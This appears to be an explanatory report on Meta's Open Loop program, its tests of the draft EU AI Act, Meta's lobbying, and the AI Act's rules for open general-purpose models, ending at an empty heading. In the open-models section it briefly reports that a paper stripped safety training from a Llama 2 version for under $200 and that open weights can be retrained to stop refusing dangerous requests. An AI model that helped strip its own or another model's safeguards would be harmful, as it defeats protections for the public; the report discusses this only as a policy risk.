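# Open Loop and Meta's AI policy and lobbying

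## How Open Loop works and where it fits in Meta's policy work

Open Loop is a Meta program that has other companies try out rules for AI and data, then reports the results to policymakers. The rules can be draft laws, existing laws, voluntary frameworks, or texts that Meta and its partners write for the test. Meta calls the method policy prototyping. The idea comes from product design, where a team builds a rough version of something and watches people use it before finishing it. Meta also lobbies on many of the same subjects in Brussels, Washington and elsewhere.

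Meta, then still named Facebook, announced Open Loop on 11 January 2021 in *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021), which also described one test in Europe and another in Asia. The work had begun in April 2020 with the Asian test, which ran with Singapore's regulators until March 2021, according to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping*. The same page dates the start of the EU AI Act test to September 2020, which cannot be right, since the European Commission did not propose that law until April 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Andrade and Zarra, 2022) dates the test's first part to June and July 2022.

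### The first European test

In its launch post, Facebook set out four steps: write a prototype rule, have companies apply it to their own products, revise it based on the results, and send recommendations to policymakers. The first European program followed these steps between September and November 2020. It focused on the Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA), a procedure companies use to examine the risks of an automated decision system before using it.

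The idea came from Facebook. In its February 2020 White Paper on AI, the forerunner of the AI Act, the Commission proposed having regulators or outside auditors check AI systems before deployment. According to Andrade and Kontschieder's *AI Impact Assessment* (2021), Facebook objected that this could overburden developers and offered a more flexible alternative, modeled on the impact assessments that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires. Companies would assess their own systems and consult a regulator before deployment only if they found a high risk that they could not reduce. Regulators could act against a company that skipped the assessment or failed to take reasonable measures.

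To make this testable, Facebook and the consulting firm Considerati then worked with the program's other members to produce a prototype law, laid out like a real statute, and a playbook explaining how to comply with it. Under the law's central article, an organization must consider the risks to people's rights and freedoms before it deploys a system. If a high risk is likely, it must carry out a full ADIA. It must always do so when there is potential for unfair discrimination or loss of personal control, or when the system is used on a large scale. In the assessment, the organization has to describe the system and its purpose, judge the quality and representativeness of the training data, identify the risks to people, and set out measures against them.

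Ten startups and young companies took part, and each chose one of its own products. Feedzai used a system that flags possible fraud when people open bank accounts. RiAtlas used one that classifies patients' health from clinical records and smartwatch readings, and Rogervoice used a telephone service for deaf people. In the first week, the companies read the prototype law and answered questions about its terms. In the second they simulated an assessment, and in the third they commented on it. The organizers gave them the playbook only in the fourth week, to compare the law alone with the law plus guidance. Unbabel and Reface left after the first week.

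The companies said they understood the law, but only half felt confident that they could carry it out. All of them identified some risks, but most looked for faults in the system itself, such as biased data or poor accuracy, and gave much less attention to its wider effects on people. They also tended not to judge how serious each risk was or how much risk remained after the countermeasures, which were two of the four things the law was meant to produce.

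After reading the playbook, every participant said it would change its assessment. Evo, which sells automated pricing and supply software, realized that its product might affect shoppers' freedom of choice, which it had not previously considered. Andrade and Kontschieder also report what share of companies had taken each of the playbook's ten steps unprompted. For example, 60 percent had looked for conflicts between values, and 40 percent had considered the side effects of their own countermeasures. These percentages are less reliable than they appear, because all ten are multiples of 20, which is consistent with five respondents but not with eight.

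For the revision step, the paper suggested reworking the prototype's definitions of roles, because Allegro.ai, which sells infrastructure for building AI models, had not recognized itself as either a "developer" or a "user". The final step was a list of recommendations. The first was that lawmakers should identify high-risk AI through a procedure rather than fixed lists of sectors or uses.

That advice is close to what Facebook had already told the Commission, and the test does little to support it. Every company applied the procedural rule, and none applied a list-based rule or went through an outside check, so there was nothing to compare the procedure with. One result even counts against the advice, since companies left to their own judgment interpreted "high risk" more narrowly than the text defined it. The recommendations to publish practical guidance alongside the law and to avoid duplicating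 GDPR assessments follow much more directly from what participants did and said.

The burden of an ADIA is harder to judge. Andrade and Kontschieder called the time and resources involved significant but saw no sign that an ADIA would overburden the participants. They also noted that a thorough assessment can take from three months to over a year, while these companies did a quick, unenforced simulation. They warned that results from startups might not carry over to larger firms, a category that includes Facebook.

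### The later programs

Most of the later programs worked with a text or subject that public authorities had already taken up. The table combines dates and descriptions from Open Loop's Singapore page and its *Program Overview*. "None named" means that these summaries mention no government partner, though officials may still have taken part.

| Place | Start | What companies tested or helped develop | Government partner |
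|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Asia-Pacific | April 2020 | Guidance on explaining AI decisions, from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework | Infocomm Media Development Authority; Personal Data Protection Commission |
| EU | September 2020 | ADIA | None named |
| EU | June 2022 | The 2021 draft of the AI Act | Two Estonian ministries; Malta Digital Innovation Authority |
| Brazil and Uruguay | September 2022 | Guidance on technologies that help remove identities from personal data | None named |
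| India | January 2023 | A framework for involving stakeholders in AI development | None named; the partners were ArtEZ University of the Arts and The Dialogue |
| United States | Late 2023 | The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | None named; NIST received feedback |
| United Kingdom | September 2024 | The AI principles of the Competition and Markets Authority | None named |
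| India | July 2025 | Anonymization under the data protection act and its draft rules | None named |
| Mexico | Not given | A framework and playbook for transparent and explainable AI | None named |

The AI Act program was the largest, with more than 50 companies.

### Who pays and who chooses

Meta pays for Open Loop, and its AI policy staff run it. Norberto Andrade, who signed the launch post as Facebook's global policy lead for digital and AI ethics, co-wrote the reports on ADIA and the AI Act. By 2023, when Meta's newsroom published *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023), he was the company's director of AI policy. Another manager, Laura Galindo, led Open Loop while also serving in Meta's delegation to AI bodies of the Council of Europe and the OECD, according to her Rise of AI speaker profile, *Laura Galindo*. Open Loop is therefore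 part of Meta's policy department, though that does not show that anyone skewed its results.

Outsiders contribute a good deal to Open Loop. Its *How we work* says that policymakers give strategic guidance and vet the outcomes, academics supply subject knowledge, civil society groups speak for the people the technology affects, and companies do the testing. Consultants can also have a large part. Considerati, for example, contributed to ADIA's method, content and analysis.

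For ADIA, the organizers picked both the topic and the ten companies, and one participant, Irida Labs, publicly thanked Facebook for the invitation. Under the current method, the organizers assemble the partners only after analyzing the rule, which includes searching for requirements that "look unclear, technically unfeasible and costly". A search for such requirements will tend to find problems of clarity, feasibility and cost. Drafters can use these findings, but the findings do not settle whether a rule is worth having. Open Loop's test criteria also include effectiveness and the impact on different groups. But the testers are the companies that would have to obey the rule, and a few weeks of testing with them will reveal more about the burden of compliance than about the harm the rule prevents.

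Meta says it runs Open Loop because governments debate laws at length but seldom test them before they take effect, and a small trial can expose bad drafting cheaply. This is a good argument, supported by the ADIA companies' trouble with apparently clear wording. Meta also has a commercial interest because it builds and uses AI on a huge scale. It benefits from rules that are clear and cheap to follow, and it would also benefit if lawmakers adopted a lighter rule than they had planned.

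### Meta's other channels

Open Loop is a small part of Meta's dealings with governments. The most visible part is direct lobbying. Companies that lobby the EU institutions declare their spending, in bands, in a public Transparency Register. Meta declared costs of between €9 million and €10 million for 2023, according to LobbyFacts' copy of its entry from May 2024, *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*. It also declared 41 people doing the equivalent of 18.45 full-time jobs, excluding anyone who spent 5 percent or less of their time on lobbying. The entry lists 222 meetings with commissioners, their close advisers or directors-general since late 2014. One, on 1 December 2023, was about the AI Act and took place a week before negotiators agreed on the law's final shape.

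Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published a more recent analysis of the register in October 2025. They ranked Meta first among technology companies, with spending of at least €10 million a year, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, an account of their study. The figure is a minimum because they counted the bottom of each spending band. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that the digital industry's total spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025 and that Meta held more meetings with members of the European Parliament than any other company in the study.

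Companies in the United States report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Meta spent $6.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, compared with $4.6 million for Amazon and $3.4 million for Google, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). It disclosed $7.08 million for the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), a site that tracks the filings. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts the latest figure, for the third quarter, at $5.9 million, again the most of any large technology company. These totals cover every subject Meta lobbies on, including taxes, trade and encryption, so they cannot show how much it spends on AI alone.

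Meta also answers public consultations, as it did with the White Paper, and works through other organizations. Its EU entry lists trade associations that it belongs to or sponsors, such as DigitalEurope and BusinessEurope, and think tanks such as Bruegel and the Centre for European Policy Studies. The entry also lists consultancies. The best paid, Trilligent, received between €400,000 and €500,000 in 2023. On its political engagement page, Meta lists well over a hundred American associations and research groups and says that working with them does not mean endorsing every position they take.

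Paying for research can buy influence that is harder to see. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch group critical of corporate power, gives the example of a December 2025 congressional hearing on the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Two speakers had ties to a think tank that Meta and Amazon help fund, and their written testimony did not mention the funding. Open Loop is more transparent, since the ADIA report names Facebook as its backer on the second page.

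Meta's US election giving is a separate channel. US law bars companies from giving to federal candidates but lets them set up a political action committee (PAC) that can. According to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta's PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, with 52 percent going to Republicans and 46 percent to Democrats. The company can spend directly on state elections where the law allows. It also supports candidates through four political organizations: the American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future Project, Making our Tomorrow, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California.

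Open Loop does not appear on Meta's political engagement page or in the parts of its 2024 EU register entry that describe Meta's goals, the laws it tracks, its memberships and its consultants. The entry gives only one total for all lobbying, so readers can't tell whether it includes Open Loop's costs. The omission is not evidence that Meta broke the register's rules, but someone who read only these disclosures would not learn that the program exists.

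### The AI Act in outline

Meta's EU entry listed the AI Act among its lobbying targets at the same time as Open Loop was testing it. Open Loop tested the draft that the Commission proposed in April 2021, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, and hoped to inform the negotiations over the final text. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, carry the heaviest duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and some AI-generated content come with duties to inform people, and most other uses face few new obligations. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, which develops and supplies a system, and a smaller set fall on the deployer, which uses it at work. The Act lists most high-risk uses, which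 is the kind of fixed classification that the ADIA report had advised against. For most of them, however, providers may check their own compliance, which is closer to what Facebook had wanted. The law entered into force in August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose AI models in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

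## Testing the draft EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

Open Loop's largest program tested parts of the Commission's April 2021 draft with companies that might have to follow it. Its three strands covered the requirements for high-risk systems, regulatory sandboxes, and the draft's list of actors, such as "provider" and "user". Open Loop's program page lists five reports. The first, by Andrade and Zarra, came out in November 2022 and tested the widest range of articles. Two followed in April 2023, one on sandboxes and one proposing a different list of actors. The last two, in June 2023, covered risk management and transparency, and how to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

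EU governments agreed on their common position in December 2022 and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, so the reports appeared while lawmakers could still change the text.

### Who took part

Meta designed and ran the program with its Estonian and Maltese government partners, helped by the consultancies Considerati and Hyve Innovate. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through the European Parliament, gave the opening speech. Eva Maydell, who led the industry committee's work on the Act, was among the program's partners and observers.

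For the first report, 62 people from 53 organizations joined a closed online forum for three weeks in June and July 2022. Forty-two of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and only four had more than 250. Most developed AI, but they also included two law firms and a Lithuanian university. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, discussed open-ended ones, and worked through invented scenarios. In one, they had to decide who was responsible when a retailer hired a consultancy to build a model that selects job candidates and the model turned out to be biased against women.

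This exercise demanded less of companies than the ADIA simulation, because they mostly judged whether they could comply. The forum did not require anyone to write the technical documentation or assemble a data set that met the draft's standard. Later phases included workshops and testing sessions, according to *Bridging the gap between tech and policy innovation in Europe* (2022), an account by the participating company 2021.AI.

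### What participants thought of the draft

Most participants found the provisions they saw clear and feasible, and thought they could help produce trustworthy AI. Andrade and Zarra put this finding at the front of their report, before the complaints. It is their overall reading of the answers, which varied a good deal from one article of the draft Act to the next.

| Draft article | Question | Answers | Result |
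|---|---|---|---|
| 3, actors | Which roles do you have? | 49 | 23 chose provider alone; 9 chose provider and user |
| 3, actors | Is the line between provider and user always clear? | 48 | 45% said no |
| 3, purpose | Could you describe your system's intended purpose? | 48 | 77% said yes |
| 9, risk | Do you understand "known and foreseeable risks"? | 45 | Most did, but a substantial number understood little or nothing |
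| 9, risk | Can you foresee risks and misuse? | 45 | Most were somewhat confident |
| 10, data | Are the five data requirements feasible? | 53 | Yes for relevant and representative data; no for complete and error-free data |
| 11, documentation | Is the required level of detail clear for development methods? | 40 | Evenly split |
| 11, documentation | Could you describe in detail how the system performs and how people control it? | 39 | Most said yes |
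| 13, transparency | Can you make the system's output interpretable to users? | 37 | Most were at least somewhat confident; a substantial minority were unsure |
| 14, oversight | How much technical skill does oversight take? | 36 | Average or above |

Roles were hard to assign because many providers use other companies' models in their own products, and customers often supply training data or set requirements. A company that builds on a pre-trained model may not have access to the training information the draft required it to document. Participants could usually apply the definitions to a simple case, such as a hospital buying a finished system, but they disagreed about the hiring scenario.

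Most participants said they would assess risks even if the law did not class their system as high-risk. But when those who said they understood "known and foreseeable risks" gave examples, they mostly named faults such as biased data and poor performance. Like the ADIA companies, they paid less attention to how those faults might affect people. Their confidence that they understood the rule is therefore weak evidence that they would apply it as lawmakers intended.

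The draft's documentation requirements drew complaints both that they were too detailed and that they needed more detail, because they listed many things to document without explaining how much to write about each. Participants expected the documentation to take a lot of work, and some doubted that regulators would have enough staff to read it. Andrade and Zarra warned that the duty could become a "paper tiger".

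The forum also had an optional activity on sandboxes. Almost everyone who took part was willing to join one if it offered guidance, legal certainty and protection from enforcement.

### Complete and error-free data

The clearest objection was to Article 10 of the draft, which required the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with appropriate statistical properties. Under a literal reading, one mislabeled X-ray among a million could put the maker of a medical system in breach. An introductory recital softened this requirement by tying completeness to the system's intended purpose, but recitals only help to interpret a law, and the article itself had no such qualification.

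Participants thought it was impossible to meet the requirements that data sets be error-free and complete. Evo, a pricing software company, said that nobody will ever find such a data set. Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, said that a data set that is complete for one use may be inadequate in a new setting. LearnerShape, an education company, predicted that the rule would significantly slow AI development in Europe. The company stood to lose from the rule, and the forum did not test its prediction.

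The moderators then showed participants a milder version under discussion in the European Parliament, which called for data that was as complete as possible and free of errors "to the best extent possible", given the state of the art. Andrade and Zarra called this a "best effort" approach. Some participants saw a slight improvement, while others found the new wording vague and hard to measure. The law firm TGS Baltic wanted the law to spell out when looser standards would be acceptable.

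The report's summary mentions only that participants saw an improvement, but the detailed chapter adds that they thought the wording "still falls short of the mark." Whittaker's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's digest of the report, mentions only the improvement.

The Act as adopted in 2024 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. This removes the impossible standard and addresses Wayve's point about context. It does not define what level of data quality is sufficient, which was the other half of the complaint.

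Lawmakers also changed "representative" to "sufficiently representative", although participants had rated representativeness among the most achievable requirements. The qualifier matters to the people an AI system judges, since unrepresentative data probably caused the bias against women in the hiring scenario.

Open Loop took the idea of best-effort wording from Parliament and asked companies to react to it. EU governments also included "to the best extent possible" in their December 2022 position. At most, the test gave lawmakers another reason to keep a change they were already considering.

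### How far to trust the answers

Andrade and Zarra acknowledge several limits. Every participant came from the side that would have to comply, which may have biased the answers. Companies could misjudge their ability to meet the rules, and startups may not represent larger firms. The organizers did not check whether participants had identified their legal role correctly, so the apparent clarity of the definitions rests partly on self-assessment.

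Recruitment adds to these problems. Most participants joined by personal invitation, and some, including Evo and Irida Labs, had already tested ADIA. Meta offered participants talks with its AI researchers and with its team for PyTorch, an open-source framework for building AI models. It also offered advertising credits to selected companies that continued to the second phase. These rewards were modest, but they came from a sponsor with a stake in the law. The number of answers fell as the forum went on, from 53 on data to 36 on oversight, and those who stayed may have differed from those who dropped out.

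Not all participants had an interest in lighter rules, however. At least five sold tools for governing AI, and strict legislation can benefit such companies. One was Credo AI, whose global policy director, Evi Fuelle, also spoke at the launch event. In the post *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes*, Fuelle (2023) argued that companies should always assess AI systems for every kind of risk, and that everyone in the supply chain should have a reason to demand proof of fairness. Fuelle also warned that an explanation of a model's behavior can give people false confidence in a wrong answer. These positions do not seem to favor deregulation, though the post ends by advertising Credo AI's compliance platform.

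The program had some protection against a slanted result. Its partners and observers included public authorities, academics and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Andrade and Zarra published their questions and the number of answers to each. They also quoted participants who wanted tougher rules, such as the VR Hive, which thought every AI system should come with documentation of its data. But Andrade and Zarra do not describe what the outside experts changed, so it is hard to tell how much of a check those experts were.

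None of this made up for the absence of the people whom high-risk systems affect. In another scenario, a company was developing a tool for criminal courts to predict reoffending, and its executives knew that it might discriminate by race. Participants had to say what remaining risk would be acceptable. Some would accept a small bias if the tool outperformed human judges, or if people who were wrongly sentenced could get restitution. Others would accept no risk if no human took part in the decision. Defendants, who were not in the forum, might have answered differently. The wider program did plan to involve end users, and it included an EU survey about telling people when they are interacting with AI, a much milder problem than a biased sentence.

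Open Loop also announced that participants had commented on the provisions' cost-effectiveness. The first report doesn't estimate what compliance would cost or how much harm it would prevent, so its evidence is about the provisions' clarity and feasibility.

### What Meta told lawmakers

In March 2023, Andrade and Zarra condensed the first report's nine recommendations into six for Meta's newsroom:

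1. Define responsibilities along the AI supply chain more clearly.
2. Give more guidance on risk assessment and data quality, especially to smaller companies.
3. Replace the demand for complete and error-free data with a best-effort standard.
4. Make documentation duties clear and simple, with guidance and templates.
5. Distinguish between the audiences for information about AI systems, and ensure that there are enough qualified people to oversee them.
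6. Make sandboxes more effective through legal certainty and cooperation with regulators.

The forum provides solid evidence for the first two and for the call for templates. The third has good evidence against the old wording but less for the new one, because the post presents "best effort" as something participants encouraged and leaves out their doubts. The fourth comes with a warning from participants that overly detailed rules could create red tape. Participants had worried about the workload, but Andrade and Zarra themselves tentatively drew the broader conclusion that the draft was too prescriptive.

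The post also leaves out the main finding, that most participants thought the provisions clear and feasible. It does not mention their tendency to overlook harm to people, or the recommendation that regulators have enough staff to check documentation. A lawmaker who read only the post would have thought worse of the draft and better of the companies than the full report justifies.

Two of Meta's AI policy staff wrote the post for the company's newsroom, so it was Meta's own advocacy as well as a summary of research. Facebook had earlier objected to outside checks, and the ADIA report had objected to fixed lists. Both objections were still relevant to the 2021 draft, which listed high-risk uses and required providers to show compliance before selling a system. The forum tested neither of those rules nor the draft's outright bans, so its results can't show whether the 53 organizations shared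 Meta's view on them.

Participants' concerns about the supply chain could work against Meta, which supplied PyTorch and AI models to other developers. Several participants wanted such suppliers to share more information or responsibility. The hiring scenario included a "social technology company" that closely resembled Meta and provided an open-source framework like PyTorch. Few participants held this company responsible for the bias, but one thought it unfair for such a company not to disclose a dangerous flaw it knew about.

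### Did the final Act follow the recommendations?

Open Loop claims that the 2024 Act incorporated many of its key recommendations. Its program page names four areas: tailoring duties to the level of risk, establishing sandboxes, providing guidance, and clarifying definitions. Similarities between the Act and these recommendations would not prove that Open Loop influenced it, because many others also gave input. The Commission alone received feedback on its draft from 304 actors, according to *Proposals for the AI Regulatory Sandbox in Spain*.

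The claim is weakest on risk levels. The 2021 draft was already risk-based, as Andrade and Zarra themselves noted, and none of the nine recommendations in their first report was to adopt that structure.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) confirms that the 2021 draft also included sandboxes. Parliament had been calling for them since 2019. Genicot's *Implementing AI regulatory sandboxes* (2025) explains that the draft let countries decide whether to set one up, while the final Act makes them mandatory in every member state. Participants also avoid fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith.

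That comes close to the protection from enforcement that the forum wanted. But academics and other stakeholders had also criticized the draft for lacking liability protection, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes*. Companies did not get everything they asked for. Ahern (2025) points out that a sandbox cannot relax the law or create a presumption that a product complies with it.

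Andrade and Zarra had also suggested letting companies test systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The final Act allows this under Article 60, which Genicot and Moraes (2025) examine in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*. In their report's endnotes, however, Andrade and Zarra trace the proposal to the French and Czech governments, which chaired the Council's negotiations in 2022.

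Participants also hoped that sandboxes would help improve the rules. National authorities must now send the EU's AI Office annual reports on their sandboxes, and these reports may inform revisions of the law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The same article cites critics who think the evidence for sandboxes is thinner than supporters suggest.

The Act is a better match on guidance. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the high-risk requirements and to create a simplified documentation form for small companies, which is close to the template participants wanted. It also narrows "foreseeable" risks to reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. That partly answers Credo AI's complaint that the draft did not make clear which risks companies should assess.

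The Commission has been slow to issue guidance on the Act. In June 2026 it was still consulting on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Its draft guidance on telling people when they are dealing with AI, the subject of Open Loop's fifth report, had come out only a month earlier (European Commission, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, 2026).

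The Act replaced the draft's term "user" with "deployer". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) lists six kinds of operator under the Act: providers, deployers, authorized representatives, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. The Act did not create the "co-provider" role that Andrade and Zarra had suggested for companies that build a system together. They had also noted that the draft's list left out patients and job applicants, and the new list leaves them out too.

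The Act did more about the relationships between companies. Suppliers to high-risk systems must agree in writing with the provider on how they will share information and help it, as CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) explains. This addresses the gap participants had found, but Parliament's legal affairs committee had proposed clearer responsibilities in August 2022, three months before the first Open Loop report. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt from the written agreements unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption would cover a framework such as PyTorch but not a model such as Llama, which falls under rules that lawmakers added after the 2021 draft.

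## Open models and the rules on general-purpose AI, from 2023

The 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI by its uses. This does not suit a large language model, which one company trains and thousands of others build into many kinds of products. EU governments were discussing such general-purpose models by late 2021, but their joint position of December 2022, adopted the week after ChatGPT came out, left the Commission to fill in most of the detail later. By June 2023 Parliament wanted duties that applied directly to the developers of these models. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties for all developers and reserved the heaviest for the largest models. These rules became Chapter V of the Act.

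The companies in Open Loop's 2022 forum never saw the rules on general-purpose AI in Chapter V of the EU AI Act, and none of Open Loop's later programs tested them. Yet the rules are meant to solve a problem that came up in the forum, namely how to document a pre-trained model that someone else built.

### What Chapter V requires

The provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

- Document how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the EU's AI Office or national regulators on request.
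- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting opt-outs from text and data mining.
- Publish a summary of the training content, following the AI Office's template.

Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties but not from the two about copyright and training content. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and information about its architecture and use.

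The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering, a duty that fits poorly with a model anyone can download.

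### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) puts the pre-training compute of Meta's largest open model of 2024 at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. A common rule of thumb gives the same figure by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from), then by six. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, that is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25.

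The Act therefore presumes that the 405B model poses systemic risk, and the model could not qualify for the exemption under any license. Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, because it was on the market before the duties began in August 2025.

The license matters more for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models because both fall under the threshold. With about 15 trillion training tokens each, the same formula gives roughly 6 × 10^24 operations for the 70B version and 7 × 10^23 for the 8B. Meta released all three sizes under its own community license, which lets most people use, change and share the models for free, including commercially. But any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta can refuse. The license also forbids certain uses.

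That probably fails the Act's test. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licenses that restrict use once a company passes a certain number of users, but allow narrow limits for safety. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could disagree. On the Commission's reading, Meta would have to provide full documentation even for its smallest Llama model.

### Meta's case for open models

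In March 2024, Meta responded at length to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, which was studying whether the government should restrict open weights. Meta (2024) argued that open models let small businesses build products that would otherwise cost too much, so that the benefits of AI do not go only to a few large companies. It also argued that developers who have the weights can adapt a model to their own data more cheaply, and with more control over that data, than they could through a connection to someone else's servers.

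On safety, Meta argued that outsiders who can examine a model will find flaws that its maker misses. It added that closed models can leak or be stolen, and that only the developer then knows enough to limit the damage. It also warned that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would supply them instead.

The argument about access is the most convincing, since downloading a model gives a company options that renting one doesn't. The argument about competition is only half right. Open weights help companies that build on models compete with each other, but few companies can afford to train a leading model, and the rest depend on those few continuing to release theirs. Meta cited estimates that training would soon cost more than $1 billion, and said that releasing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all".

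Meta had fairly clear business reasons for supporting open models. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models is not how Meta makes money. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's. A free model costs Meta little in lost sales and makes it harder for other companies to charge for theirs. These reasons don't make Meta's arguments for open models wrong, but the arguments could stop suiting Meta if it started selling access itself.

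The main objection to open models is that they can be misused. Anyone with the weights can train a model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper from Palisade Research, describes removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Developers can forbid certain uses, but people can ignore the ban. Meta banned military use of Llama, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early version.

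Meta answered that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning what an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. This is a sensible test, but the result can change with each new model. Meta accepted this when it said that not every model should be open. It had limited access to Audiobox, which generates speech, because people might use it to impersonate others. The NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and that the government should keep monitoring the risks.

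The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says that Llama is not open source. Meta said in its NTIA response that open source had no settled definition for AI. It preferred to describe openness as a spectrum and wanted providers to decide how open each part of a model should be. It also thought developers should share training data less routinely than weights, which limits the outside scrutiny it was promoting. Under the AI Act, the definition of open source determines whether a provider has to write the documentation.

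### From the 2024 letters to the Code of Practice

In August 2024, Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, then the chief executive of Spotify, wrote that Europe could benefit greatly from open-source AI but had fragmented and inconsistent rules. They objected to regulating new technologies in advance for theoretical harms. In September, Meta joined Ericsson, Spotify and other companies and researchers in an open letter that called for quick, consistent decisions on using Europeans' data to train AI.

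These letters were mainly about data protection law. In June, Meta had paused, at the request of its Irish regulator, its plans to train on European users' public posts. The September letter described open models as something Europe might miss out on, but its request was about data and had little to do with Chapter V.

That changed with the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it as a voluntary guide to meeting the Chapter V duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign. Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared European businesses'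 fear that overreach would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and hold back companies that wanted to build on it, according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

The Commission replied that companies had to comply with the Act whether or not they signed. Kroet explains that those that signed could expect more legal certainty, while the others would face more inspections. OpenAI had already said that it would sign, and Google and Anthropic had not yet taken a position, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Google and Anthropic were both on the Commission's list of signatories in August, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

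Kaplan's statement did not identify which measures he thought went too far. One plausible candidate is the code's general expectation that outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. The Act's article on such models requires testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. Facebook had objected to outside checks in 2020, though Kaplan did not mention them. Still, the code is voluntary and does not bind companies that don't sign it, so Meta could choose its own way to comply with the Act.

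Mistral's signature weakens the idea that the code was unworkable for companies that release open models. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and it signed even though it had recently asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. The Commission refused that request, according to The Decoder. Meta later went further and asked the EU to delete Chapter V.

### What Meta releases now

Meta's current models belong to the Muse family, which began with Muse Spark in April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. At least two Muse models are open. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. The model uses the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open-source license with no limit on the number of users. That removes the main obstacle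 that Llama's license posed under the AI Act.

The other model is much larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of its weights on 15 October. By the rule of thumb used above, counting only active parameters, the model would cross the EU's threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens, before adding any compute from later training stages.

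Meta does not promise to open every model. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, Constantin reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The company had already told the NTIA in 2024 that it decided case by case, but its emphasis has changed since then. Zuckerberg called open source the way forward in 2024, then wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. The October announcement promotes Muse Spark Open as the best American open-weight model, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presents it as a response to China. The NTIA response gave a similar warning about other countries filling a gap.

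### The US program

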